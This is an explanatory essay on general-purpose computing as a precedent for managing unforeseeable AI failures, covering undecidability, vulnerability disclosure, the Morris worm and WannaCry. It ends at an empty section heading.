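# General-purpose computing as a precedent for managing AI failures that cannot be listed in advance

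## Why nobody can list a general-purpose computer's failures in advance

A general-purpose computer carries out whatever program its user gives it. The maker of a pocket calculator builds the instructions into the hardware and knows, when the device is sold, nearly everything it will ever do. The maker of a laptop, phone or server does not know this, because the same hardware may run a company's accounts and a game, and people with no connection to the maker write most of the software. Operating systems, which manage a computer's hardware on behalf of other programs, are open in the same way, and so is the internet. All of these systems fail, and attackers misuse them, in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Since the late 1980s, engineers, companies and governments have developed practices for living with such failures. They publish flaws, send fixes to machines already in use, confine programs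 to limit the damage a bad one can do, and use several layers of protection.

General AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, raise the same question because they attempt any task a user describes, and their developers cannot list their uses or failures before release. Whether the practices that made computers tolerable could do the same for AI depends on why computing needed them and what made them work.

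### One machine for every program

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the idea in 1936, as a thought experiment about what a person following rules could calculate. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares and a head that sits on one square at a time. At each step, the head moves one square left or right, writes a mark, or erases one. A finite table of instructions determines which of these it does and which instruction comes next. A different table makes a different machine, and a table with twelve entries is enough to double a row of marks. Turing then designed a single machine, called the universal machine, that starts with another machine's table written on its tape and does whatever that other machine would have done.

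The security researcher Jonathan Spring (2023) explains in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the processor in a modern computer is a universal machine in silicon. Loading a program amounts to copying a new table onto the machine's tape. This is cheap and convenient, since one chip serves every purpose and its designer need not know what software it will run. But the designer also cannot review the device's behaviour before selling it, because most of the programs it will run do not exist yet.

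### What no program can find out about other programs

Inspecting each new program before it runs and rejecting the bad ones cannot fully make up for this, because Turing proved that such inspection has a limit. He asked whether a given program, on a given input, will ever finish or will run for ever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a week, the observer does not know whether it will stop on the eighth day.

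Suppose somebody had written a checker, H, that could always tell whether a given program would halt on a given text. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H reports that the program halts, and stops if H reports that it runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it, so H is wrong either way and no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether that program halts on that text. D reverses the entries along the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But D is itself a program, so it should also have a row in the table,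 which is a contradiction.

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. His theorem covers any property of what programs do when they run (as opposed to how their text looks) that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. To learn whether some program A halts, one could write a new program that first runs A inside a simulation, where it can touch no real files, and then deletes a user's files. The new program deletes the files exactly when A halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for leaking a password or sending spam.

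This still allows useful tools. A virus scanner can be right about many programs, though it must give a wrong answer or no answer for some.

### Whether software ever runs out of flaws

Spring applies these results to security, where they bear on a dispute about how to spend money. A few terms need defining first. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate the owner's security policy, written or assumed. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch removes a vulnerability by changing software already in use. A mitigation makes an exploit less likely or less harmful but leaves the vulnerability in place, as when an administrator disconnects a faulty component from the network.

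Whether a program's behavior counts as a vulnerability depends on its owner's policy. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks. The server is working as intended if its owner runs it as a public service, but it has a vulnerability if its owner meant it for one office only. A full list of the same code's failures would therefore have to cover policies that nobody has adopted yet.

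Security writers disagree about how many software vulnerabilities remain to be found. Dan Geer thought them scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the world market. Bruce Schneier thought them plentiful but unevenly spread, so that good practice removes many of the easy ones. If Geer is right, it makes sense to hunt down the rest, but Spring argues that any modern piece of software always contains more.

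The theoretical half of the argument starts with a function that takes a machine, its input and the number of one of its states, and reports whether that state is secure. For the function to be well defined, its user must know how far the numbering of the states runs. The numbering ends if and only if the machine halts, so anyone who could compute the function could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This step depends a good deal on how Spring defines the function, but Rice's theorem gives the same result more directly.

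Spring gives two reasons why nobody can check every state of a real computer, even though its memory, unlike that of Turing's computers, is finite. First, a program with a network connection or a person at the keyboard can go on reading and writing indefinitely, which in effect gives it an endless tape. Second, even a completely isolated program has too many states to check. A program that may use 3.5 gigabytes of memory, as it might on a mid-range phone of 2020, has 256 to the power of 3.5 billion possible states. That number has more than eight billion digits, whereas searching through a 78-digit number of possibilities already takes long enough to protect secrets.

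Testing does not find every failure. The usual method, fuzzing, means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see what breaks. Fuzzing finds many flaws, but if 300 hours of it turn up nothing, the tester has learned little about what flaws remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring points out that this method fails for software flaws because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because two rounds of fuzzing are not statistically independent.

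The theorems rule out a general method for certifying that a list of flaws is complete, but they do not prove that the supply of flaws is "effectively unlimited". A program that prints one word and stops may have no flaws, and a vast number of states does not show that any of them is dangerous. The claim of an effectively unlimited supply is a judgement about ordinary large software. Researchers have tried to test that judgement by counting flaws, notably in the operating system OpenBSD.

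Spring's advice still holds if only the weaker claim is true, because an organisation that cannot know whether it has found the last flaw should plan for another. Spring argues that it should keep up the engineering habits that reduce flaws, and favour quick patching and resilience, which is a network's ability to keep providing an acceptable service when parts of it fail or come under attack. Dividing a network into segments can make it more resilient, since a break-in then stays in one segment. Managers should also stop being surprised by each new vulnerability.

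### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Undecidability limits methods that must work for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, and they have. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel (the innermost part of an operating system), whose developers produced a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Spring cites other cases. Microsoft proved properties of the code that interprets incoming network data in a component of Windows, which eliminated many kinds of flaw in that component. In a project of DARPA, the American defence research agency, programmers wrote aviation software partly in languages deliberately less powerful than a universal machine, so that they could prove more about it. The work led to a prototype Boeing helicopter.

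Such proofs can cover many states at once, which weakens the argument from sheer numbers. A loop that fills one kilobyte of memory can leave that memory in any of 2 to the power of 8,192 states, and a prover may cover them all with one logical statement a couple of dozen characters long. Spring accepts this but replies that the statements themselves multiply. If every kilobyte of the phone's memory were reduced to one statement, the number of possible interactions between statements would still have about a million digits. Some methods avoid much of this problem by treating regions of memory separately, but only for narrow properties, such as whether a program ever tries to use an address that points to nothing.

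The larger difficulty lies outside the program. A proof shows only that code matches its specification, so proven code can still implement a bad design. Analysts who examined the specifications of common file formats and industrial control protocols found vulnerabilities and ambiguities in the specifications themselves. A proof about code also assumes that the hardware works correctly. An attack known as rowhammer can change the contents of memory by rapidly accessing neighboring cells, and correct software does not guarantee protection against it. The verified part of a system must also exchange data with firmware, the operating system and ordinary applications, few of which come with proofs.

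Engineers can specify a kernel, whose purpose they know, but they cannot write a specification that covers everything people will do with a general-purpose computer, because they have no list of those uses.

### The price of openness

In *The Generative Internet* (2006), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called this openness generativity, a technology's capacity "to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". A technology is more generative the more effort it saves, the more tasks it suits, and the easier it is to master and obtain. Paper rates well on all four measures, while an airliner rates poorly on most. The personal computer and the internet together rated higher than anything else Zittrain could identify. In a later essay for Boston Review, he recalled that Steve Jobs had no clear idea what people would do with the Apple II. Then in 1979 Dan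 Bricklin released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, and businesses began buying the machine to run it.

The openness that let in VisiCalc also lets in malicious code, and fixing particular bugs does not change this. As long as owners can run outside software, some of them will run software that harms them or other people on the network. Zittrain contrasts this with the American long-distance telephone system. In the early 1970s hobbyists discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the 2,600-hertz tone that marked a line as idle, and they used it to make free calls. AT&T moved its control signals out of the voice channel, and the trick stopped working. The company could do this because it ran the whole network, which only had to carry conversations. A similar fix for the internet and the personal computer would have removed the openness people valued in them.

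At the end of 2005, *An end to PCs* (Zittrain, 2005) predicted that the personal computer would begin fading away the following year. The Boston Review essay cited a December 2005 survey which found that 81 percent of home computers lacked basic protection, such as up-to-date antivirus software. It also cited one researcher's estimate that close to 30 million machines were in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals use for spam and extortion. Zittrain expected consumers to lose patience and turn to "safe information appliances", such as phones and game consoles, which their owners could not reprogram, and thought society would then lose its source of new uses for computers.

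Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, wanted to keep general-purpose computers as much as Zittrain did but rejected his reasoning. In *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer*, Stallman wrote that hijacked machines were "a problem, but not a catastrophe", and that most users ignored them rather than panicking. He argued that people bought restricted devices because they were small, or because a low purchase price hid later charges. Apple had reported that owners had unlocked a quarter of all iPhones, which did not suggest that users wanted locks. A locked device would also not protect anyone from a fraudulent e-mail. Another reply in the Boston Review forum attributed appliances to the tendency of general-purpose technologies to specialise as they age. A cash register, for example, is often an ordinary computer with a special keyboard.

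Neither man's prediction quite came true. There was no stampede, and people still run programs from anywhere on their personal computers, but gatekeepers did arrive. From 2008 Apple let outsiders offer iPhone software only through its store, after vetting each program, and it later opened a similar store for the Mac. Zittrain (2011), in *The PC is dead. Why no angry nerds?*, complained of the shift but noted that Macs and Android phones still accepted code from elsewhere. He attributed the stores' dominance partly to fear of malware and partly to the extra click or two needed to get software outside them, which he thought was enough to put people off.

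Android has since tightened its restrictions on installing apps, and Google gives security as the reason. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) reports that the company found over 90 times more malware from "sideloaded" sources, meaning apps that owners install from outside its official store. Google has an interest in steering people to its store, and the figure does not show how much malware an identity check will stop. On 30 September 2026 Google began requiring developers to verify their identity, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). The requirement will start to extend worldwide in January 2027. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that owners will still be able to install unverified apps, but must first change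 a setting, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They will also be able to use a programmers' tool, according to Google's timetable in *Android developer verification*. So Zittrain was right about the direction of change and one of the motives, and Stallman was right that users would not leave.

### Removing only the unwanted programs

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to remove a computer's bad uses and keep all the others. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones from cars, he wrote, and the cars remain cars. They do not try to redesign the wheel to stop bank robbers, because nobody can make a wheel that is useless to robbers and useful to everyone else. A computer is like the wheel in this respect, although asking for "a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds like asking for a car without a hands-free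 phone. Doctorow described the computer that manufacturers sell as an appliance as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box", because it could still run every program, but hidden software overrides its owner's instructions.

Rice's theorem supports the core of the claim, because it implies that no filter can sort all programs perfectly by what they will do. Gatekeepers get round this by sorting on other grounds. Apple's reviewers accept or refuse each program, and they can make mistakes, while Google's new rule is based on who wrote an app rather than how it behaves. An operating system can also block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, which requires no prediction. All these controls let some harmful programs through or keep some good ones from users. Doctorow's impossibility therefore applies only to a computer that runs every program except the unwanted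 ones, and it does not make partial control useless.

### What "acceptably safe" means

Nobody can list every failure in advance or build a perfect filter, so computing has a more modest standard of safety. A platform is acceptably safe when failures continue but people find them, contain them and recover from them with losses they accept. Zittrain's proposals for the personal computer fit this standard. He suggested splitting each machine into a "Green" half for important documents and a "Red" half for experiments, with a button to restore the Red half to a safe state, so that failures would be "contained as learning experiences rather than expanding to catastrophes".

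Spring counts four burdens in managing flaws: the harm from leaving a flaw alone, the risk that a fix will break something, the labour, and the downtime. Reducing one can increase another. Most flaws do little damage and most fixes go smoothly, which makes the exceptions hard to plan for: one flaw let in ransomware that stopped an oil pipeline for four days, and some security updates have wrongly flagged vital parts of Windows as malware and disabled the computer. The burdens also fall on different people. A software company pays to search for flaws before release, while its customers pay for installing patches and for any later break-ins, so a level of risk that suits the seller may not suit the buyer. Spring considers it an open question whether defenders can make the next flaw so expensive to find that attackers stop looking.

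This standard depends on discovery, because operators cannot contain or repair a flaw they have not heard about. People who find flaws do not always have a reason to tell the operators.

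## The Morris worm and how flaws came to be disclosed

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, broke into computers across the United States, partly through a weakness that several people had already reported. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) records that the University of California at Berkeley had heard about a dangerous setting in its mail software, but its next release still had it switched on. The attack started an argument about who should be told of a flaw and when, and today's disclosure practices grew out of that argument.

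### How the worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on the evening of 2 November. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening or installing anything. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, used mainly by researchers. Morris's worm could infect two common kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, if they ran Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system or a related one.

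The Morris worm could enter a computer in four ways. One used the mail program, sendmail, which had a testing option that let a stranger address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine carried them out. Another used the finger program, which answers queries about a computer's users and copied each query into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explained that the worm sent 536 bytes, which overran this space and changed the place in memory from which the program took its next instruction. The machine then ran code contained in the query.

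The worm also guessed passwords. Unix stored scrambled passwords in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble its own guesses (the user's name, the name backwards, a list of 432 words) and look for matches. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. Many machines also let in users from certain other machines without a password, so one break-in could give the worm access to a whole local network.

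Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. The usual figure of 6,000 goes back to a television interview in which MIT staff estimated that 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 machines had caught it. Eichin and Rochlis admitted that this was "a pure guess", but reporters applied the percentage to the whole internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users and estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or at most 5 percent of the internet. Orman's *The Morris Worm* (2003) gave at least 5 percent, and Zittrain's Boston Review essay gave 5 to 10 percent. A figure of 5 percent or less has better support, because the Harvard researcher's estimate was based on questioning users.

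The worm deleted nothing, but it did damage by overloading machines, which was a mistake if Morris truly wanted only to count the computers on the network. Each copy was supposed to look for others on the same machine, and when two met, one would quit. But the copy that was due to quit first went through a long round of password guessing, copies that arrived within seconds of each other often failed to make contact, and one copy in seven never looked for others. Spafford thought the copies that never looked were probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis stressed the timing errors. Copies accumulated until some machines stopped working, which is how administrators noticed the worm. Without these errors, it might have stayed hidden for days or months.

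University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. Before 6 a.m. the next day, Berkeley posted instructions for repairing sendmail and renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine. Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, installed a mail fix on one computer, but the worm returned because the other routes were still open. Berkeley posted a repair for finger that night, and by Friday evening most sites were clear.

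The fixes travelled more slowly because many sites had shut down their mail or left the network, which also cut them off from instructions. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard sent an anonymous warning that named the finger flaw, hours before the teams studying the worm found it. The message got stuck at a mail relay and took 26 hours to reach MIT.

### Why the answer was a coordination centre

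On 8 November more than 75 researchers and administrators met to review the attack. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) lists their 11 recommendations. The first was to set up a centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. Others included an emergency telephone service to distribute fixes and a way to check that a fix was genuine, but none involved redesigning the network.

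Within weeks of the worm, DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It had a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies, handle information about flaws and fixes, and encourage precautions. It could recommend action but not order it.

The centre addressed problems that the attack had exposed. People had not known whom to call, and Los Alamos, another government laboratory, had received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert to choose between them. There was nobody to carry out a redesign, because the internet consisted of more than 500 independently run networks. GAO saw no technical fix that would close every security hole while preserving the access researchers valued. Spafford wrote that openness had helped to defeat the worm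 as well as to spread it, since programmers everywhere could study its code and share repairs.

The harm also seemed too small to justify rebuilding the network. The Harvard researcher estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million, and the two large government sites with their own figures had lost mainly staff time. The harm was limited partly by luck. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different worm could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

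### The quarrel over publication

CERT gave people somewhere to report a flaw, but they still disagreed about what to tell everyone else. The first dispute was over the worm's code. The MIT team published a full description of how the worm worked but kept its reconstructed source code private, because anyone could have added a destructive line to the code and released the worm again. Writing a new worm from the description would have taken far more skill. Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor, argued that the code should eventually be published.

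The best argument for keeping flaws secret while software is still in use is that publishing them shows attackers where to look, and many users will be slow to protect themselves. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a fix for a hole in its file-transfer program. Over the next two months intruders used that hole to break into Livermore and the Mitre Corporation. Mitre had fixed many of its machines but missed the one they entered, while Livermore was still waiting for a patch from another vendor. Scott Culp of Microsoft took up the argument in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which blamed researchers for publishing the details that worm writers then used.

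In its early years, CERT generally kept a flaw quiet until the maker had a fix, however long that took. Impatience with this policy helped Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, become the main forum for full disclosure, where anyone could publish the details of a flaw at once. Supporters argued that attackers might already know of the flaw, that owners who heard about it could at least switch off the faulty part, and that makers hurried only when customers were watching. The sendmail option supports the last two arguments. Berkeley had left it on despite the reports, while Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, had switched it off. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches, each needing tests, and that distributing them could cost millions of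 dollars.

Most of the industry now accepts coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The software's maker is told about a flaw first and has time to prepare a fix, but cannot delay publication indefinitely. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Users are still exposed during the wait if an attacker has found the same flaw, and do not know that they need protection.

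### From report to catalogue entry

A typical case begins when someone who finds a flaw sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to CERT/CC or another coordinator. The maker's engineers confirm or dispute the flaw. If they confirm it, they work out which versions it affects, then write a fix and test it, because a hurried patch can introduce new flaws.

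The maker works on the patch under a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, or only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. When the patch is ready, the maker releases it with a public notice. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time, or somewhat later to give users time to install the patch. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

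The flaw also receives an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which the research organisation MITRE launched in 1999 because different security tools used different names for the same flaw. Each entry has a short description, links to further information and an identifier made up of a year and a serial number. A flaw can have an entry even if no fix exists. MITRE and other authorised bodies, including many software makers, assign the identifiers, often before publication so that every notice can use the same one.

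Disclosure is harder when many vendors share a flaw. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to feed false answers to the servers that look up internet addresses. The flaw, CVE-2008-1447, affected products from many vendors. If one vendor had patched early, attackers could have studied its fix and attacked the other vendors' customers. The vendors therefore met in secret in March and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details private until August, but they leaked on 21 July, and working exploits appeared within days.

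People who find flaws also need a reason to report them. In 1995 Netscape began paying people who reported flaws in its browser. Many companies now run such programmes, known as bug bounties, and pay more for more serious flaws. A bounty competes with what an attacker or a government might pay for the same flaw, and may be lower. Some programmes pay only if the finder stays silent about the flaw.

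The law can also discourage people who find flaws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Morris was convicted, punishes unauthorised access, and testing a system's security without permission can look much the same. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare system, although a judge lifted it later that month. Many companies now promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law.

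### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) provides the main evidence that public disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to examine how the time a vendor took to release a patch depended on whether the flaw was public. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For a hypothetical vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5 percent and cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than the rest. Vendors responded more slowly to disclosures that did not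 come from CERT/CC.

Flaws were not published at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The researchers could adjust for severity, but a finder may also publish because attacks have begun or a patch is nearly ready, and either would make disclosure look more effective than it is. The study also measured when vendors released patches, not whether customers installed them or suffered fewer break-ins. In a separate study of attack data, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks. The evidence supports putting pressure on vendors but does not show how long a deadline should be.

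### A legal duty in Europe

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues pointed out in *Get Ready* (2026) that most of these arrangements are voluntary. Shortly afterwards, the European Union made part of the process compulsory. Reporting duties under its Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, and the full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to phone apps.

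EU rules require a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Severe security incidents follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers send the reports to national response teams through a platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened in September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The European Commission notes that in exceptional circumstances a team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries.

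This duty is narrower than coordinated disclosure. It applies once attackers are using a flaw, and it requires the manufacturer to inform the authorities rather than the public. A manufacturer that receives a private report of a flaw nobody has exploited need not report it under these rules.

### What disclosure needs

Disclosure depends on the finder and the maker agreeing that something is a flaw. The finger bug was clearly an error, and Berkeley fixed it by replacing a routine that did not check the length of its input. But the sendmail option was a documented feature, and users liked the convenience of moving between machines without a password, so a site's administrators could know about either one without thinking it needed to be fixed.

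Someone must also be able to make the repair. Sites with Berkeley's source code could fix their own systems, while Livermore had to wait for a fix from its other vendor. For AI models, even finding the right recipient for a report is difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a person who discovers a flaw affecting several developers' models has to report it to each developer separately.

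The fix then has to arrive before attackers find the flaw. A 90-day deadline relies on attackers not finding it in that time, which becomes less likely as AI speeds up the search. Melissa Hathaway raises this concern in an article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Even a prompt fix protects only the machines that receive it. In 1989, site managers told GAO that fixes often went uninstalled because the people responsible were part-time, lacked the skill, or feared that a new version would bring new errors.

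## WannaCry and the limits of patching

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began locking files on Windows computers around the world and demanding money to unlock them. On 14 March Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, so most owners had had two months to install it. Many had not, for reasons that arise in the steps between writing a fix and installing it.

### From a corrected line to a protected machine

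To patch a flaw, a programmer first finds the lines of code responsible for it. Most flaws in ordinary software come from programming mistakes, and Lohn and Hoffman (2022) note in *Securing AI* that a programmer can often correct one with a simple change in one place. The 1988 repair to the finger program was such a change.

The maker then tests whether the change breaks anything else. The security company CrowdStrike described its routine for testing and releasing new program versions in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Engineers test the parts separately, together and under heavy load. The company then installs the new version on its own computers, then on those of customers who take new versions early, and finally offers it to everyone. Cautious customers can stay one or two versions behind.

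The maker signs each update with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The receiving computer checks this code and rejects the file if somebody has tampered with it. Every customer gets the same file, so an organisation's security staff can find unprotected machines by checking which version each one runs.

Microsoft changed how it distributed fixes after several worms in the early 2000s. Code Red (2001), Slammer and Blaster (both 2003) all used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, in Slammer's case six months earlier. In October 2003 the company moved to a monthly release, normally on the second Tuesday, so that administrators could plan their testing. In 2004 a large update to Windows XP prompted users to turn on automatic installation, and Windows 10 later made it the default. Large organisations still usually choose when to install updates, because an update can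 break other software they depend on.

### How WannaCry spread and stopped

WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the US government, most likely the National Security Agency (NSA), found the flaw before 2014. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and reportedly used the tool for more than five years. Officials worried that others might exploit the flaw too, since important American systems ran the same software, but they did not have it fixed. The government had a process, in place since 2010, for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws, but Schneier noted that it was unclear whether every flaw went through it.

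A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool and published it online (Fortune, 2017). They published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released its fix. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that governments were stockpiling flaws and called for a rule requiring them to report flaws to software makers. Such a rule would have brought the fix forward by years, but computer owners would still have had to install it.

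The March fix covered every version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, from Vista to Windows 10. Computers with automatic updates switched on were safe, according to Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). Microsoft had ended normal support for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, and most of their owners received no fix until the day of the attack, when Microsoft took the "highly unusual step" of releasing one for them.

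The attack began at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May. WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and typically demanded $300 in bitcoin. It also tried the exploit on other computers on the local network and at random internet addresses.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who wrote under the name MalwareTech, returned from lunch that afternoon to find reports of attacks on hospitals across the country. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) recounts that he ran a copy of the worm and saw it try to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address as a matter of routine, having registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to track infected machines.

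Hutchins did not yet know that the worm checked that address before encrypting a computer's files, and quit if it got a reply. By registering the address, he had disarmed new infections everywhere. In the early evening, a colleague told him that he had instead set off the encryption. Another researcher's findings contradicted this, so Hutchins ran the worm with the address reachable and then unreachable, and confirmed that he had stopped it.

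Hutchins thought WannaCry's check for a reply from an unregistered address was a clumsy attempt to avoid study. Researchers run malicious programs in isolated test environments, some of which answer every request, so a reply from an unregistered address would suggest that somebody was watching. *WannaCry* (2017), published by his employer, Kryptos Logic, rejected the popular story of an accidental hero, because finding and registering such addresses was his job. This particular address happened to work as an off switch.

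The switch was only a mitigation, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Kryptos Logic also had to keep the address working while unknown attackers flooded it with traffic. The company estimated that the worm had locked a few hundred thousand computers before the switch took effect, and had since reached 2 to 3 million more without locking them. The estimates are rough because the company counted internet addresses, and many computers can share an address.

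The kill switch may also have made patching seem less urgent. At one organisation, infections began only on 18 May, and within a week its network had contacted the kill-switch address nearly 150,000 times. Kryptos Logic suspected that many such organisations did not know they were exposed, since nothing on their screens had changed.

### The health service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-known victims, though it was not a specific target. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them. Of the other 46, some shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and some shared data with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices.

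NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install Microsoft's fix. It could not order them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. National bodies did not require organisations to confirm that they had patched until the evening of 12 May. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44 percent of GP practices had installed the necessary fixes.

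NHS trusts could not always install a fix themselves. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and their suppliers handled the updates, often with poor support. Trusts could still have disconnected the scanners from the rest of the network, though staff would then have had to do some work by hand. Better firewall settings would also have protected computers without the patch.

Staff switched to pen and paper, and five trusts diverted emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients urgently referred for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. Trusts reported no harm to patients, though any harm they failed to notice or report would not have been counted.

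NHS England ended its emergency response on 19 May, a week after the attack. Staff had worked through the weekend to restore systems from backups and type in the records they had kept on paper. National bodies said no NHS organisation had paid the ransom. The service was fortunate that the attack came on a Friday, when most GP practices were about to close for the weekend, and that Hutchins registered the address the same day.

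### Which computers the worm infected

The National Audit Office reported that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and that their owners had not installed the fix. Only about 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Many early accounts nevertheless blamed XP, and Lohn and Hoffman repeated in 2022 that reliance on it had left the NHS particularly exposed.

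Data from outside the NHS show the same pattern. The antivirus company Kaspersky found Windows 7 on more than 97 percent of the infected machines it saw, while the ratings firm BitSight put the share at 67 percent, according to Ars Technica. Kaspersky could see only computers running its own software, which may explain part of the gap. Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, said in Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* that the company had seen fewer than a dozen infected XP machines, most of which seemed to belong to people testing the worm.

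Laboratory tests by Kryptos Logic suggest why Windows XP computers did little to spread WannaCry. The company attacked clean computers with the worm and infected Windows 7 after several attempts, but one version of XP stayed uninfected and another crashed at random. XP did contain the flaw, and its files were encrypted if somebody ran WannaCry directly on the machine, but the worm's exploit did not work reliably against it. XP computers may therefore have crashed during the attack.

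For most of the infected machines, a free fix already existed but had not been installed. The attack therefore shows the need to get patches installed more than the need to replace old software such as XP or support it for longer.

### What the attack cost

Estimates of the worldwide loss from WannaCry vary more than tenfold. The risk-modelling firm Cyence put it at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017). About a week later, *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss* (Gallin, 2017) gave Cyence's figure as $8 billion. In June, Reuters' *Second major cyber attack in two months disrupts businesses around world* (2017) also attributed an $8 billion estimate to Cyence, but for the combined loss from WannaCry and a later attack. Microsoft said the later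 attack used a variant of the malicious program Petya and some of WannaCry's methods of spreading.

All these figures are early projections, and the $8 billion is the least reliable because the reports disagree about what it covers. The attackers earned little. CBS News reported that victims had paid less than $100,000 in the first days, and one security executive expected most organisations to rebuild from backups. The health department later made a "broad estimate" that the attack cost the NHS £92 million, including £19 million of lost patient care, according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*.

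### When the update causes the failure

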